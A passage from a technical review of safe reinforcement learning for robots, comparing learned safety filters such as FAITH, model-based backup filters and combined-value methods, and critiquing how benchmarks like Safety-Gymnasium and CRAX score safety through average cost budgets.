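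Krasowski and colleagues are cautious about the ranking. They call for the same comparison on more complex benchmarks, to test whether their observations hold there, and for safety rules more varied than holding a position or reaching a goal without a collision.

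## A learned safety filter on a 29-joint humanoid

The comparison on the pendulum and quadrotor relied on a safe set that Krasowski and colleagues computed in advance. Nobody can compute such a set for a humanoid, so Zhang and colleagues train neural networks to estimate it. Their method, FAITH, corrects 29 joint targets at once and needs neither a model of the robot's motion nor a formula for a barrier. But it needs a simulator in which the robot can fail, because the networks learn about violations from examples. FAITH therefore lacks the protection during training that most action-constraining methods offer.

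The system uses four networks. A task policy proposes actions, and a filter corrects the unsafe ones. A safety critic estimates how much harm an action will lead to, and a backup actor proposes the least harmful action. Only the task policy and the filter run on the deployed robot.

### Estimating the worst future harm

V(s), the lowest peak of the harm function h that any policy can achieve, shows whether a state is feasible. Using it to judge an action requires a model that predicts the next state. A safety critic avoids this by scoring the state and the action together. Q(s, a) is the lowest peak harm the agent can achieve if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

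Q(s, a) = max( h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ),

where s′ is the next state. An ordinary critic adds up rewards, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. The safety critic keeps only the worst moment. In a feasible state, the safe actions are those with Q(s, a) ≤ 0.

When the cart is at position 0.8 with speed 0.6, and h = p − 1, Q is −0.02 for full braking, 0.04 for coasting and 0.074 for an acceleration of 0.5. Of these three actions, only full braking is safe.

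The critic learns from recorded steps, which already contain the next state, so it does not have to predict it. Finding the best a′ is harder, because it would mean searching 29 dimensions for every training example. The backup actor μ replaces this search. It is a network trained to output the action with the lowest Q in each state. The critic then learns to match the target

y = (1 − γₕ)h(s) + γₕ max( h(s), Q(s′, μ(s′)) ).

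The discount γₕ, slightly below 1, makes repeated updates converge, which the undiscounted equation does not guarantee. But it also makes distant dangers look smaller. Suppose h stays at −0.2 for 50 steps before an unavoidable violation of 0.04. With γₕ = 0.99, the discounted value is

0.99⁵⁰ × 0.04 − (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) × 0.2 ≈ −0.055,

so the critic would classify a doomed state as safe even if it had learned its target perfectly.

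Learned safety critics are older than FAITH. Recovery RL (2021) estimated the chance of a future violation and handed control to a separate recovery policy when that chance was too high. Zhang and colleagues list Recovery RL among the methods that learn a safety test but still filter online.

A critic is reliable only for situations like those in its training data. FAITH keeps a large store of past steps, including unsafe ones and ones close to the boundary, so the critic does not forget them as the policy improves. The backup actor also controls the robot some of the time, because the critic's target depends on the actor's choices and would otherwise be based on untried actions. On the humanoid, the actor is penalized for deviating from recorded actions.

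### A network in place of the search

The ideal filter would execute the nearest action with Q(s, a) ≤ −δ, where δ is a safety margin. Since Q is a neural network, this is no longer a quadratic program, and solving it before every action would be slow. FAITH trains a filter network to output the corrected action ã directly, by minimising

‖ã − a‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, ã) + δ).

The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises actions that the critic considers unsafe, and its weight λ grows during training.

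If the weight λ is too small, the filter allows violations even with a perfect critic. Suppose the policy proposes 0.5 for the cart and δ is zero. With λ = 20, the minimum is at ã = −0.14, and even full braking after that stops the cart only at 1.03. The correction reaches the safe limit of −0.648 only when λ is at least about 39.

When no action is safe, the penalty is positive for every action, so a large λ pushes the output towards the least harmful one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the filter minimises its objective exactly, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For the cart, D² is 4. For 29 joint targets, each with a range of 2, D² would be 116, so keeping the same bound would require a λ 29 times as large.

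### Training through the filter

The task policy learns with PPO, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Training uses what Krasowski and colleagues call the naive record, with no penalty for interventions, so the policy learns to avoid interventions only where they reduce its reward.

Safety data updates the critic, backup actor and filter, while reward updates only the task policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that the safety and reward objectives therefore cannot conflict within a single update.

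### What the filtering theorem requires

The theoretical support for this design comes from Oh and colleagues. Let φ(s, a) be the action that a filter executes when the policy proposes a. They call the filter perfect if, in every feasible state,

- φ(s, a) is in Safe(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in Safe(s).

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that every episode starts in a feasible state, and that rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, it states that no violation occurs during training, which follows from the induction proof for safe actions. It also states that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems converges with the filter in place, if its usual conditions still hold. Finally, if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return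 that any safe policy can achieve.

The proof of the last claim compares two optimisation problems. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) takes exactly the values in Safe(s), so

max over a ∈ A of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′) ] = max over b ∈ Safe(s) of [ r(s, b) + γE V(s′) ].

The left side describes an agent that can propose any action and has a filter, while the right side describes one that can identify the safe actions and chooses among them. In each expectation, s′ is the state that follows the executed action. The best returns of both agents satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution because of discounting.

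The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. Replacement and projection therefore have the same best achievable return if they use the same safe set, and their different scores on the quadrotor must come from how well the agents learned.

A learned filter fails the theorem's conditions in several ways. It can accept unsafe actions. For example, if the critic underestimates harm by 0.02 for every action of the cart, the highest accepted acceleration rises from −0.648 to −0.32. A margin of δ = 0.02 would cancel this error, but with an accurate critic the same margin would reject every action except full braking, breaking the second condition. FAITH's filter also keeps changing while the policy learns. Zhang and colleagues therefore state that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of their trained controller.

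Oh and colleagues ran into the same problem in their car simulations. They trained a safety critic and a fallback policy, then built two filters from them. The first checked only the critic's estimate. It led to fewer violations than either baseline but did not eliminate them, even with the best-performing threshold of the several they tried. The second simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps to check that the car could stop safely, and it prevented all violations. The simulation can catch the critic's mistakes because a stationary car is known to be safe. However, the violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps of task training, not the two million steps spent training the safety networks beforehand.

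### The cart and the car

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on the cart with limits at −1 and 1, whose feasible set has a formula. They trained each method three times and tested it from 4,096 random starting states, 350 of which were infeasible. From feasible starts, FAITH never violated a limit and earned an average return of −220.64, compared with −219.37 for the best possible controller. A barrier that ignored the acceleration limit was nearly safe only when it was very cautious, and it earned −241.39.

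FAITH's peak harm averaged 0.1499 from infeasible starts. The braking formula gives an average of 0.15 for full braking from such states, so the filter had learned almost exactly the right response. A policy trained with a heavy penalty for violations did equally well from these starts.

The second test was Car-Circle, in which a car with two driven wheels earns reward for circling quickly inside a walled area. FAITH had no violations, whereas every baseline had some. The table shows what happened in both tests when Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the method:

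| Version | Cart, return | Cart, safety rate | Car, return | Car, safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% | 19.20 | 100% |
| New policy trained through the finished filter | −221.09 | 99.98% | 18.46 | 100% |
| Policy trained without the filter | −230.45 | 97.52% | 8.96 | 98.44% |
| No data from the backup actor | −221.63 | 83.87% | 18.17 | 97.66% |
| Sampled search instead of the filter network | −220.65 | 100% | 18.84 | 96.88% |
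| A quarter of the maximum λ | −208.23 | 0.01% | 18.98 | 95.31% |

Training the policy through the filter more than doubled the car's return. Freezing the filter and training a new policy made little difference, so the changing filter does not seem to have harmed learning much. The cart calculation predicts the failure with a smaller λ.

The sampled search draws 1,025 random actions and, among those the critic accepts, executes the one closest to the proposed action. It was 18 times slower than the filter network on both systems. The search uses the same critic and policy as FAITH, yet the car still had violations. In each failed episode, either the critic accepted a harmful action or it accepted none of the samples. The car's perfect score with the filter network is therefore weak evidence that the critic is accurate.

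Zhang and colleagues did not time the search on the humanoid, where it would cover almost none of the action space. A grid of about 1,025 actions allows 32 values per dimension for the car's two wheels, but only 1.27 per dimension for the humanoid's 29 joints.

The car's 100% safety rate may also be based on fewer test episodes than the cart's. All the safety rates published for Car-Circle are multiples of 1/384, which suggests 128 test episodes for each of the three training runs. With no failures in 384 episodes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

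### Keeping a walking robot away from people

For the humanoid, the protected regions are areas of floor that extend upwards without limit, such as the space around a person. In Walking-Avoid, the robot follows a velocity command while every part of its body stays outside these regions. Push-Avoid adds a push at the start of each episode. Falling counts as a violation only if part of the robot enters a protected region, so FAITH's filter does not have to keep the robot on its feet. The task reward covers walking and balance and penalises contact forces, especially on the head and hands.

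The comparison includes an ordinary walking policy and the same policy with a reduced-order barrier on its velocity command. A barrier with a gain of zero forbids any commanded approach to a region. The results over 4,096 simulated episodes were:

| Method | Walking-Avoid, safety rate | Walking-Avoid, return | Push-Avoid, safety rate | Push-Avoid, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
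| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116.3 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| Barrier, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 115.5 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH and the two most cautious barriers each failed in about two episodes. FAITH's return was 8% higher than that of the better of these two barriers, a difference far too large to be chance variation between episodes. The barrier with a gain of 1 had almost the same return as FAITH but failed in 12 episodes. If the two were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 80 comparisons. FAITH had a small but real advantage over the tested barriers. Zhang and colleagues did not test gains between 0.1 and 1, and a barrier in that range might have narrowed the advantage further.

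The results on Push-Avoid are less favourable to FAITH. It stayed safe in 3,500 of 4,096 episodes, compared with 3,462 for the barrier with zero gain. The gap is 0.93 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.79 if the two sets of episodes are independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 2.5 points, so these results do not show which method is safer. Confirming a gap of this size would take about 11,400 independent episodes per method.

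A paired comparison could be more sensitive, because both methods apparently started from the same states. The gap of 38 would be statistically significant if fewer than about 375 episodes were failures for one method but not the other. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many such episodes there were.

In Push-Avoid, FAITH earned a 31% lower return than the barrier. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FAITH giving up balance to keep the robot clear of the region. This is sensible if the robot would otherwise fall onto somebody. But the robot was about as safe with the barrier, so FAITH may often have given up balance unnecessarily.

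FAITH might still do less harm when it fails. In the episodes where every method failed, its average peak penetration was 0.153, compared with 0.165 for the best barrier. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many such episodes there were, but there can be at most 596, the number in which FAITH failed. Even with 596 episodes, the gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors in an unpaired comparison.

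FAITH's policy was trained with its filter in place, while the barrier corrected a policy trained without one. On the car, training without the filter cut FAITH's own return by more than half. A policy trained through the barrier, as in CBF-RL, would have been a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues left out their other baselines because they performed poorly on the humanoid, and give no numbers for them.

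Running more episodes would leave some questions open. The humanoid's feasible set is unknown, so a better filter might have prevented many of the 596 failures after a push, or almost none. On the cart, the formula determines whether failure is avoidable from each starting state. The published spread for the humanoid covers only variation between episodes, so a second training run could change the ranking.

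Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real Unitree G1, with boxes marking the protected region. A laser scanner updated the robot's view of the boxes 10 times a second, and the controller set new joint targets 50 times a second. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes. After a stronger push, it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. Zhang and colleagues gave no count of successes and failures for these demonstrations and did not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

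### A learned backup with a guarantee

If a model of the motion is available, a learned network can improve a filter without weakening its guarantee. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup policy for a filter that resembles model predictive shielding. The policy learns to bring the system into a small, provably safe region Ω from as many other states as possible. Its score for an attempt is

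βᴺ if it reaches Ω safely after N steps, and 0 otherwise,

with β between 0 and 1, so it learns to arrive safely and quickly.

At run time, the filter simulates this backup policy from the current state and calculates how a small change in that state would alter the simulated path. This turns the safety requirement at each point along the path into a linear constraint on the current action, and a quadratic program finds the nearest action that satisfies all the constraints. The backup policy's own action satisfies them in every state from which that policy reaches Ω, so the program has a solution in those states.

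The backup policy does not need a separate proof, because a bad one leads to fewer simulations ending in Ω, which makes the filter more restrictive. By contrast, an error in FAITH's critic can make the filter accept an unsafe action. However, Yun and colleagues need an exact, deterministic model in which the motion is linear in the action, and starting states from which the backup succeeds. Their optimality result is also narrower than that of Oh and colleagues, because it compares the trained policy only with others that satisfy constraints derived from the same backup.

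They trained each method ten times on each of two simulated systems and tested every trained version in 1,000 episodes. The first system was a vehicle with three state variables and two actions, whose reference path left the permitted lane. The second was a quadrotor with ten state variables and four actions, which were thrust and three rates of rotation. Its reference path was a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. Their method was safe in all 10,000 episodes on each system.

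The learned backup mainly improved performance. The quadrotor was equally safe with a hand-designed backup, but its average position error was 1.34 metres, compared with 0.59 metres with the learned one. With a barrier function, the error was 3.71 metres, because the function's formula could use only thrust, not rotation, to avoid the ceiling.

Yun and colleagues also tested the effect of the filter separately from the effect of training through it. No flight was safe when they removed the filter after training. When they added it only after training, every flight was safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45% larger. Zhang and colleagues' results on the cart and the car also showed that a policy performs better if it has learned with the filter it will use.

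The filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision for the quadrotor. Adding two walls raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312 but the decision time only to 0.82 milliseconds. Adding state variables would slow the filter more, because the time to calculate the path's sensitivity grows with the cube of their number. Going from 10 variables to the humanoid's 70 would multiply that time by 343. This growth is far slower than the exponential growth of a grid, but the added time would be a serious burden for a controller that acts 50 times a second. A humanoid would also need an accurate model of its contacts with the ground and a proven region Ω for standing. Yun and colleagues suggest that a simulator that can calculate derivatives could replace the equations of motion, but they have not tested this or run their method on hardware.

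### Putting safety into the value function

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy to learn both the task and the constraint, without a separate filter. Their method is therefore not action-constraining, but they compare it with safety filters on walking robots.

Their idea is to cap the value of future reward by a measure of safety. Let g(s) be positive in safe states, S(s, a) the safety value of taking action a and then following the current policy, and K a large number. Without disturbances, the combined value is

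J(s, a) = (1 − γ) min(r, K g(s)) + γ min( r + max over a′ of J(s′, a′), K S(s, a) ).

If an action leads to a violation, S is negative and the cap makes the action unattractive, regardless of its expected reward. K should be large enough to keep the cap above any possible return for safe actions, so that only reward matters. S approaches zero near the edge of the feasible set, so there may be no fixed K that is large enough.

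Rao and colleagues prove that learning converges to the best safe policy for systems with finitely many states and actions, under several further conditions. The result does not cover violations during training or extend to neural networks.

They first solved a version of the cart exactly, with 60,379 states and nine actions. No method violated a limit, so they compared how much return each lost relative to the best safe policy:

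| Method | Average loss of return |
|---|---|
| Masking, or projection to the nearest safe action | 0.301 |
| Replacement with the safest action | 0.452 |
| Combined value, K = 20,000 | 0 |
| Combined value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 |
| Combined value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 |

The combined value beat the filters only with a very large K. The filters were also at a disadvantage because they corrected a policy that had learned without them. The theorem of Oh and colleagues implies that a policy trained to its optimum through the same filter would have lost nothing, so the losses of 0.301 and 0.452 measure the effect of adding a filter after training.

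The larger tests covered 11 simulated control tasks, most of them with walking or running robots. The ant has the most action dimensions, with eight joint torques. An opponent pushed each robot's body, and in eight tasks the robot also had to stay below a speed limit. Rao and colleagues trained each method five times and tested each result in 300 episodes. Their method earned more than the safety filter in ten of the tasks, often by a wide margin:

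| Task | Return, combined value | Return, safety filter | Violations per episode, combined value | Violations per episode, safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,267 | 1,170 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870 | 973 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,842 | 547 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ant with a speed limit | 941 | 674 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The speed-limit rows show the first of two versions of each task. The filter had more violations than the other method in four tasks and fewer in two, and the two methods tied in the other five.

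For each group of tasks, Rao and colleagues chose the largest K that caused neither violations nor unstable training. The chosen values were between 200 and 1,200, and higher values could make training unstable on the walker. On the cart, even K = 10,000 lost more return than the filters did. The exact solution therefore explains little of the method's success on the walking robots.

As on the cart, the filter corrected a policy that had learned to ignore safety. A policy that tries to run as fast as possible will repeatedly trigger a filter that enforces a speed limit, and each time the filter substitutes the safest action, which may not help with the task. The large gaps in return show that this combination works badly, but not that joint training beats a policy trained through its filter, because neither Rao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other's method.

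## What the standard safe reinforcement learning benchmarks measure

Rao and colleagues counted violations per episode on walking and running robots, while Zhang and colleagues counted episodes without a violation on a humanoid near protected areas. Their results therefore don't show which method is better. Shared benchmarks are meant to make methods comparable by fixing the robots, the tasks and the measure. The most widely used ones measure safety by the average total cost of an episode, which suits cost-constrained methods but gives an action-constraining method almost no credit for preventing every violation.

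### Four benchmarks from 2019 to 2026

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym at OpenAI in 2019. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without running into hazards. At every step the simulator returns a reward and a separate cost, and the algorithm has to keep the average total cost per episode within a set limit.

The benchmark safe-control-gym (journal version 2022) comes from control engineering. Its systems are much smaller, but it gives algorithms the equations of motion, so model-based controllers can run alongside reinforcement learning. It records how well a controller holds or follows a target and how often it breaks a limit.

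In 2023, Ji and colleagues took over Safety Gym and extended it as Safety-Gymnasium, adding speed limits for standard simulated walking and running robots. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of test on graphics processors. On three tasks shared by both benchmarks, its peak simulation speed is 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Training a two-joint arm for 500 million steps with CRAX takes about 13 minutes.

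| Benchmark | Robots | Actions | Observations | Safety limits | Equations of motion supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Point, car, four-legged robot | 2 to 12 | Mostly lidar | Hazards and obstacles | No |
| safe-control-gym | Cart with a pole, simplified quadrotors | 1 or 2 | 2 to 6 | Bounds on states and actions | Yes |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Point, car, walking and running robots | 2 to 17 | 28 to 88 for the point and car on the hardest navigation tasks | Hazards, boundaries, speed | No |
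| CRAX | Eight, from a point to a humanoid | 2 to 17 | 11 to 376 | Hazards, boundaries, speed, height, foot contact | No |

### Sixty observations, two actions

Observation size is a poor measure of how hard these tasks are to control. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, list 28 observations for Safety-Gymnasium's point robot in the Circle task, 60 in Goal and 76 in Push. In each task, 12 of the observations describe the robot's own motion, and the rest are simulated lidar, with 16 distance readings for each kind of object. Goal has three kinds (goals, hazards and fragile vases), so 48 of its 60 observations are lidar readings. The robot has two actions, turning and driving. Replacing the point robot with a car adds 12 observations but no actions.

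CRAX's point robot has 62 observations and two actions. It can also learn from 64 × 64 pixel camera images, which raises the number of observations to 12,288 but leaves the number of actions at two. Four of the eight tasks in CRAX's main comparison have only two actions.

Two of the other tasks use a humanoid with 17 actions and 376 observations, but their safety limits are simple. One limits the robot's speed and the other limits the height of its centre of mass, as if it were walking under a low ceiling. Neither counts falling as a violation, so a humanoid that switched off its motors and fell would soon satisfy both limits. These tasks therefore don't test balance as a safety requirement, although balance is the main obstacle to constraining a walking robot's actions.

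Falling can improve the safety score on the speed-limit task because it ends the episode, leaving less time to accumulate cost. The FOCOPS algorithm had an average cost of 3.1 on this task but a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for the best safe method. Tomilin and colleagues do not report episode lengths, so the low cost could come from early falls or from standing almost still.

### What CRAX tested

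Each of the eight tasks has three difficulty levels, which mostly change one feature:

| Task | Actions | Safety limit | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 2 | Avoid hazards | From 12 hazards to 20, 8 of them solid |
| Point Circle | 2 | Stay inside a boundary | Smaller area, two added hazards |
| Point Push | 2 | Avoid hazards while pushing a block | The block's target starts to move |
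| Reacher Reach | 2 | Keep a two-joint arm off hazards | From 4 hazards to 10 |
| Walker Pathway | 6 | Keep feet out of marked zones | Largest gap between zones shrinks from 6 m to 2 m |
| Spider Lift | 12 | Keep certain feet off the floor | From 2 feet to 4, out of 6 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 17 | Stay below a speed limit | From 1.41 m/s to 0.71 m/s |
| Humanoid Height | 17 | Stay below a ceiling | From 1.30 m to 1.00 m |

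Tomilin and colleagues compared plain PPO, which ignores costs, with seven safe-learning algorithms. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward. PPO-Lagrangian learns how heavily to weigh the cost, and PPOPID adjusts that weight with a standard feedback rule from control engineering. PPOSauté gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input. P3O increases a penalty while the policy is over budget. FOCOPS limits how far each update can change the policy and balances reward against cost within that limit. CRPO improves reward when the policy is within budget and reduces cost when it isn't.

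All seven methods in CRAX's published results change how the policy learns. The results include no action-constraining method, because none of the seven checks individual actions before the robot carries them out.

Each algorithm trained for 500 million steps with ten random seeds. Tomilin and colleagues then averaged the total cost over 128 test episodes and called a policy safe if the result was below 25. In each of the 24 combinations of task and level, the safe method with the highest reward won:

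| Algorithm | Share of the 24 combinations in which it was safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |

No method was best on every task. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget only once, with a cost of 25.3 on the easiest version of Point Circle, but its reward was often low. At the hardest level of Point Goal it scored 7.0, while P3O scored 56.0 and was also safe. On the hardest version of Reacher Reach it scored 18.5, compared with 125.4 for FOCOPS. P3O's eight wins include the hardest version of Spider Lift, where no safe method scored more than 0.1.

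The ranking also depends on tuning. Tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three algorithms' scores on Point Push from 25–34 to about 81. All three then scored higher than FOCOPS, which had ranked first on this task in the main comparison.

Learning from camera images was much harder. Tomilin and colleagues tried PPO and three of the safe-learning algorithms, and on five of the eight tasks none of the four learned a meaningful policy. On the other three tasks, which all use the point robot, the agents earned less reward from images than from the usual observations and had more trouble staying within budget, especially with a camera that viewed the robot from outside. Since PPO also failed on the five unsolved tasks, the results there are evidence about learning from images but not much about safety.

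### How an algorithm uses a budget of 25

PPO-Lagrangian shows why a positive budget suits cost-constrained methods. Write J_r for the expected reward, J_c for the expected cost and d for the budget. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − d),

and after each round it changes the weight λ to

max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose d = 25 and η = 0.1. A measured cost of 30 raises λ by 0.5, so the agent becomes more careful. A cost of 20 lowers it by 0.5, and the agent takes more risks again. If risk earns reward, the process settles at a cost of about 25. The budget gives the algorithm a target that it can approach from both sides.

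The results on the easiest version of Point Goal follow this pattern, with five algorithms ending at costs between 24.8 and 25.2. FOCOPS earned the highest reward of the five, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Only PPO-Lagrangian counted as safe of the two, although their costs differed by just 0.2 and both robots were still driving through hazards.

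Average cost can be a misleading measure of a method that is supposed to prevent every violation. Suppose each step in a hazard has a cost of 1 and the budget is an average of 25 per episode. One robot spends 24 steps in a hazard in every episode, so it meets the budget with a safety rate of 0%. A second avoids all hazards in 95% of episodes but gets stuck in one for 600 steps in each of the rest. Its average cost is 30, so it exceeds the budget despite a safety rate of 95%. A third robot that never touches a hazard also meets the budget, so checking costs against the budget doesn't distinguish it from the first.

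The third robot may also earn less reward than the others, because they can take shortcuts through hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, reward fell as the budget shrank, and it fell more between 25 and 15 than between 35 and 25. They didn't test a budget of zero, but the trend suggests that a method with no violations would earn even less.

In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared their cost-constrained method with one that keeps the agent inside an estimated safe set. The safe-set method had low costs and low rewards, and they concluded that it was too conservative. It may have been, since an estimated safe set can be much smaller than the true one, but a method with a perfect safe set would also have low costs, and its rewards would be lower wherever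 the best route leads through a hazard. Comparing the methods under a cost budget can't show which explanation is correct.

The same budget is also much easier to meet on some tasks than on others. On the easiest version of Walker Pathway, plain PPO had an average cost of 15.0, so an algorithm could pass without learning anything about safety. On the easiest version of Humanoid Velocity, PPO's cost was 1,153. PPO's two wins, which put it level with PPO-Lagrangian, came on tasks where its cost happened to stay under the budget of 25 even though it ignores costs.

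CRAX does include a measure of safety during training, where action-constraining methods should do best. With C for the average cost per episode at a given point in training, it averages

max(C − 25, 0) / 25

over the whole run. By this measure P3O did worst on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, and on Humanoid Velocity it was over budget by more than 25 on average. But the formula counts only costs above the budget. An agent with a cost of 24 in every training episode scores zero, the same as an agent that never commits a violation.

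### What happens with a budget of zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that no number of catastrophic failures is acceptable, so the cost budget should be zero. They trained ten existing algorithms and their own, SB-TRPO, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 20 million steps with five seeds each. Five of the tasks use the point or car robot, and two set speed limits for simple running and swimming robots. They reported the average cost and the safety rate, which is the share of episodes with no cost.

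A zero budget stops PPO-Lagrangian from balancing reward against cost, because λ can never fall. Costs are never negative, so neither is J_c − 0. In the example above, costs of 30 and then 20 would raise λ by 3 and then by 2. Wagner and colleagues point out that the outcome then depends heavily on the starting value of λ, since a small one may allow violations and a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

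When the policy exceeds its cost budget, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) ignores reward and reduces cost as much as one update allows. With a budget of zero, it spends much of its training doing this. In videos of the trained policies, CPO's car drove back and forth near the centre of the circle it was supposed to follow, and on the Goal task it stayed away from the area with the hazards and the goal.

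SB-TRPO demands less from each update. Let c* be the lowest cost that one update could reach from the current policy πₖ. The new policy π must satisfy

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(πₖ) − β(J_c(πₖ) − c*),

with β between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20, the lowest reachable cost is 16 and β = 0.75, the update has to bring the cost down to 17. Among the policies that do so, it chooses the one with the highest reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version, with exact updates and finitely many states and actions, converges to the best policy with zero cost if one exists. The real algorithm has to estimate costs from samples and has no such guarantee.

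The results for the point robot on the hardest Goal task include these, all with a target of zero cost:

| Method | Average return | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO, a variant of CPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |

The first four methods would all meet a budget of 25, although 12 to 32% of their episodes contained a violation. The two safest methods had negative returns, which means they tended to move away from the goal. SB-TRPO was less safe than those two but offered a better compromise between safety and return. However, it ranks first on this task only if methods with a safety rate below 50% are excluded. If they are included, FOCOPS would score higher than SB-TRPO, 2.2 to 1.6, even on a measure that sets the return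 of every episode with a violation to zero.

Average cost and safety rate can also give different safety rankings. On the car's Circle task, a PPO variant similar to PPOPID had an average cost of 27, and 91% of episodes were free of violations. On the swimming task, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 6.3, but only 33% of episodes were free of violations. Only the TRPO-Lagrangian policy would meet an average-cost budget of 25.

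Wagner and colleagues then gave four of the older algorithms a budget of 15. On the swimming task, CPO's safety rate dropped from 99% to 0.1%. It presumably learned to break the speed limit a little in nearly every episode, which the budget allows. When CPO scored 99%, its swimmer sometimes stayed in place or moved backwards, so that result was not a real success either. SB-TRPO kept to the limit in 98% of episodes while swimming forwards.

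On the Goal task, RCPO, another algorithm that learns a weight for the cost, had almost no return with a budget of zero. Raising the budget to 15 lowered its safety rate from 85% to 71% but raised its return, again counting episodes with violations as zero, to 1.0, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO. A positive budget can therefore help an algorithm learn the task at all, even if the designer ultimately wants no violations.

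SB-TRPO reached safety rates of 98 to 100% on the easier tasks, but 66 to 79% on the four pushing and goal tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute the lower rates partly to the cost signal, which is 1 when the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the algorithm learns nothing from a near miss. This lack of warning before contact also hurt Dalal and colleagues' safety layer in later tests. SB-TRPO does not check individual actions, and it assumes that training happens where violations do no harm. Its developers recommend adding safeguards when the policy is deployed.

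### When a method needs more than the benchmark provides

Even if scored by safety rate, these benchmarks would not suit most action-constraining methods. A control barrier function for Point Goal needs the position and size of each hazard, the robot's speed and an equation for how the robot moves, but the agent gets lidar readings instead. An engineer could take the missing information from the simulator's code and build a filter from a braking-distance formula like the one for the cart. This filter would probably prevent nearly all violations from the first training step, while PPO-Lagrangian would still have to learn about hazards by driving into them. The comparison would mostly measure the advantage of knowing the equations.

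Hamilton-Jacobi reachability needs the same facts and much more computation. CRAX's point robot has three degrees of freedom, so its positions and speeds give six state variables, which is about the most a grid can handle. The method would also have to recompute the safe set whenever the hazards moved.

Oh and colleagues say Safety-Gymnasium provides no information about the dynamics, so they had to add information to run their look-ahead filter on it. The filter relied on safety networks trained in advance, on access to the simulator before each action, and on the car being safe once it stopped. Oh and colleagues also fixed the positions of the walls and pillars, so the safety networks only had to learn one layout for each task.

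CPO, one of their two baselines, had none of this help and learned more slowly. With longer training, its return eventually matched that of the filtered agents on the Goal task, but on Circle it stayed below that of the agent with the look-ahead filter. These results fit their theorem, but they can't show which method makes better use of the same information, because the filter could query a simulator and CPO could not. The same caution applies to FAITH's perfect safety rate on a similar car task, since its safety networks were also trained on violations in a simulator.

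Withholding the extra information also makes the comparison unfair, because a barrier function can't run without equations of motion, and a version that learns them from data is a different method with weaker guarantees. Of the four benchmarks, only safe-control-gym supplies equations to every method. The largest system in its original release is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two actions.

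## How to test action-constraining methods more fairly

None of the four standard benchmarks supplies equations of motion for anything larger than a simplified quadrotor. A fairer test would run a single task on everything from a point robot to a humanoid and give every method the same information about the robot. Nobody has published such a test. Separate papers already use most of the measurements it needs, but the design below, which combines them, is inferred from gaps in earlier comparisons.

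### One task on larger and larger robots

As in the humanoid test of Zhang and colleagues, the robot has to keep every part of its body out of a protected region, here while moving to a goal. Its motors can change its speed only gradually, so it needs room to stop. The task stays the same at every level, and only the body changes:

| Level | Robot | State variables | Action dimensions | Exact feasible set |
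|---|---|---|---|---|
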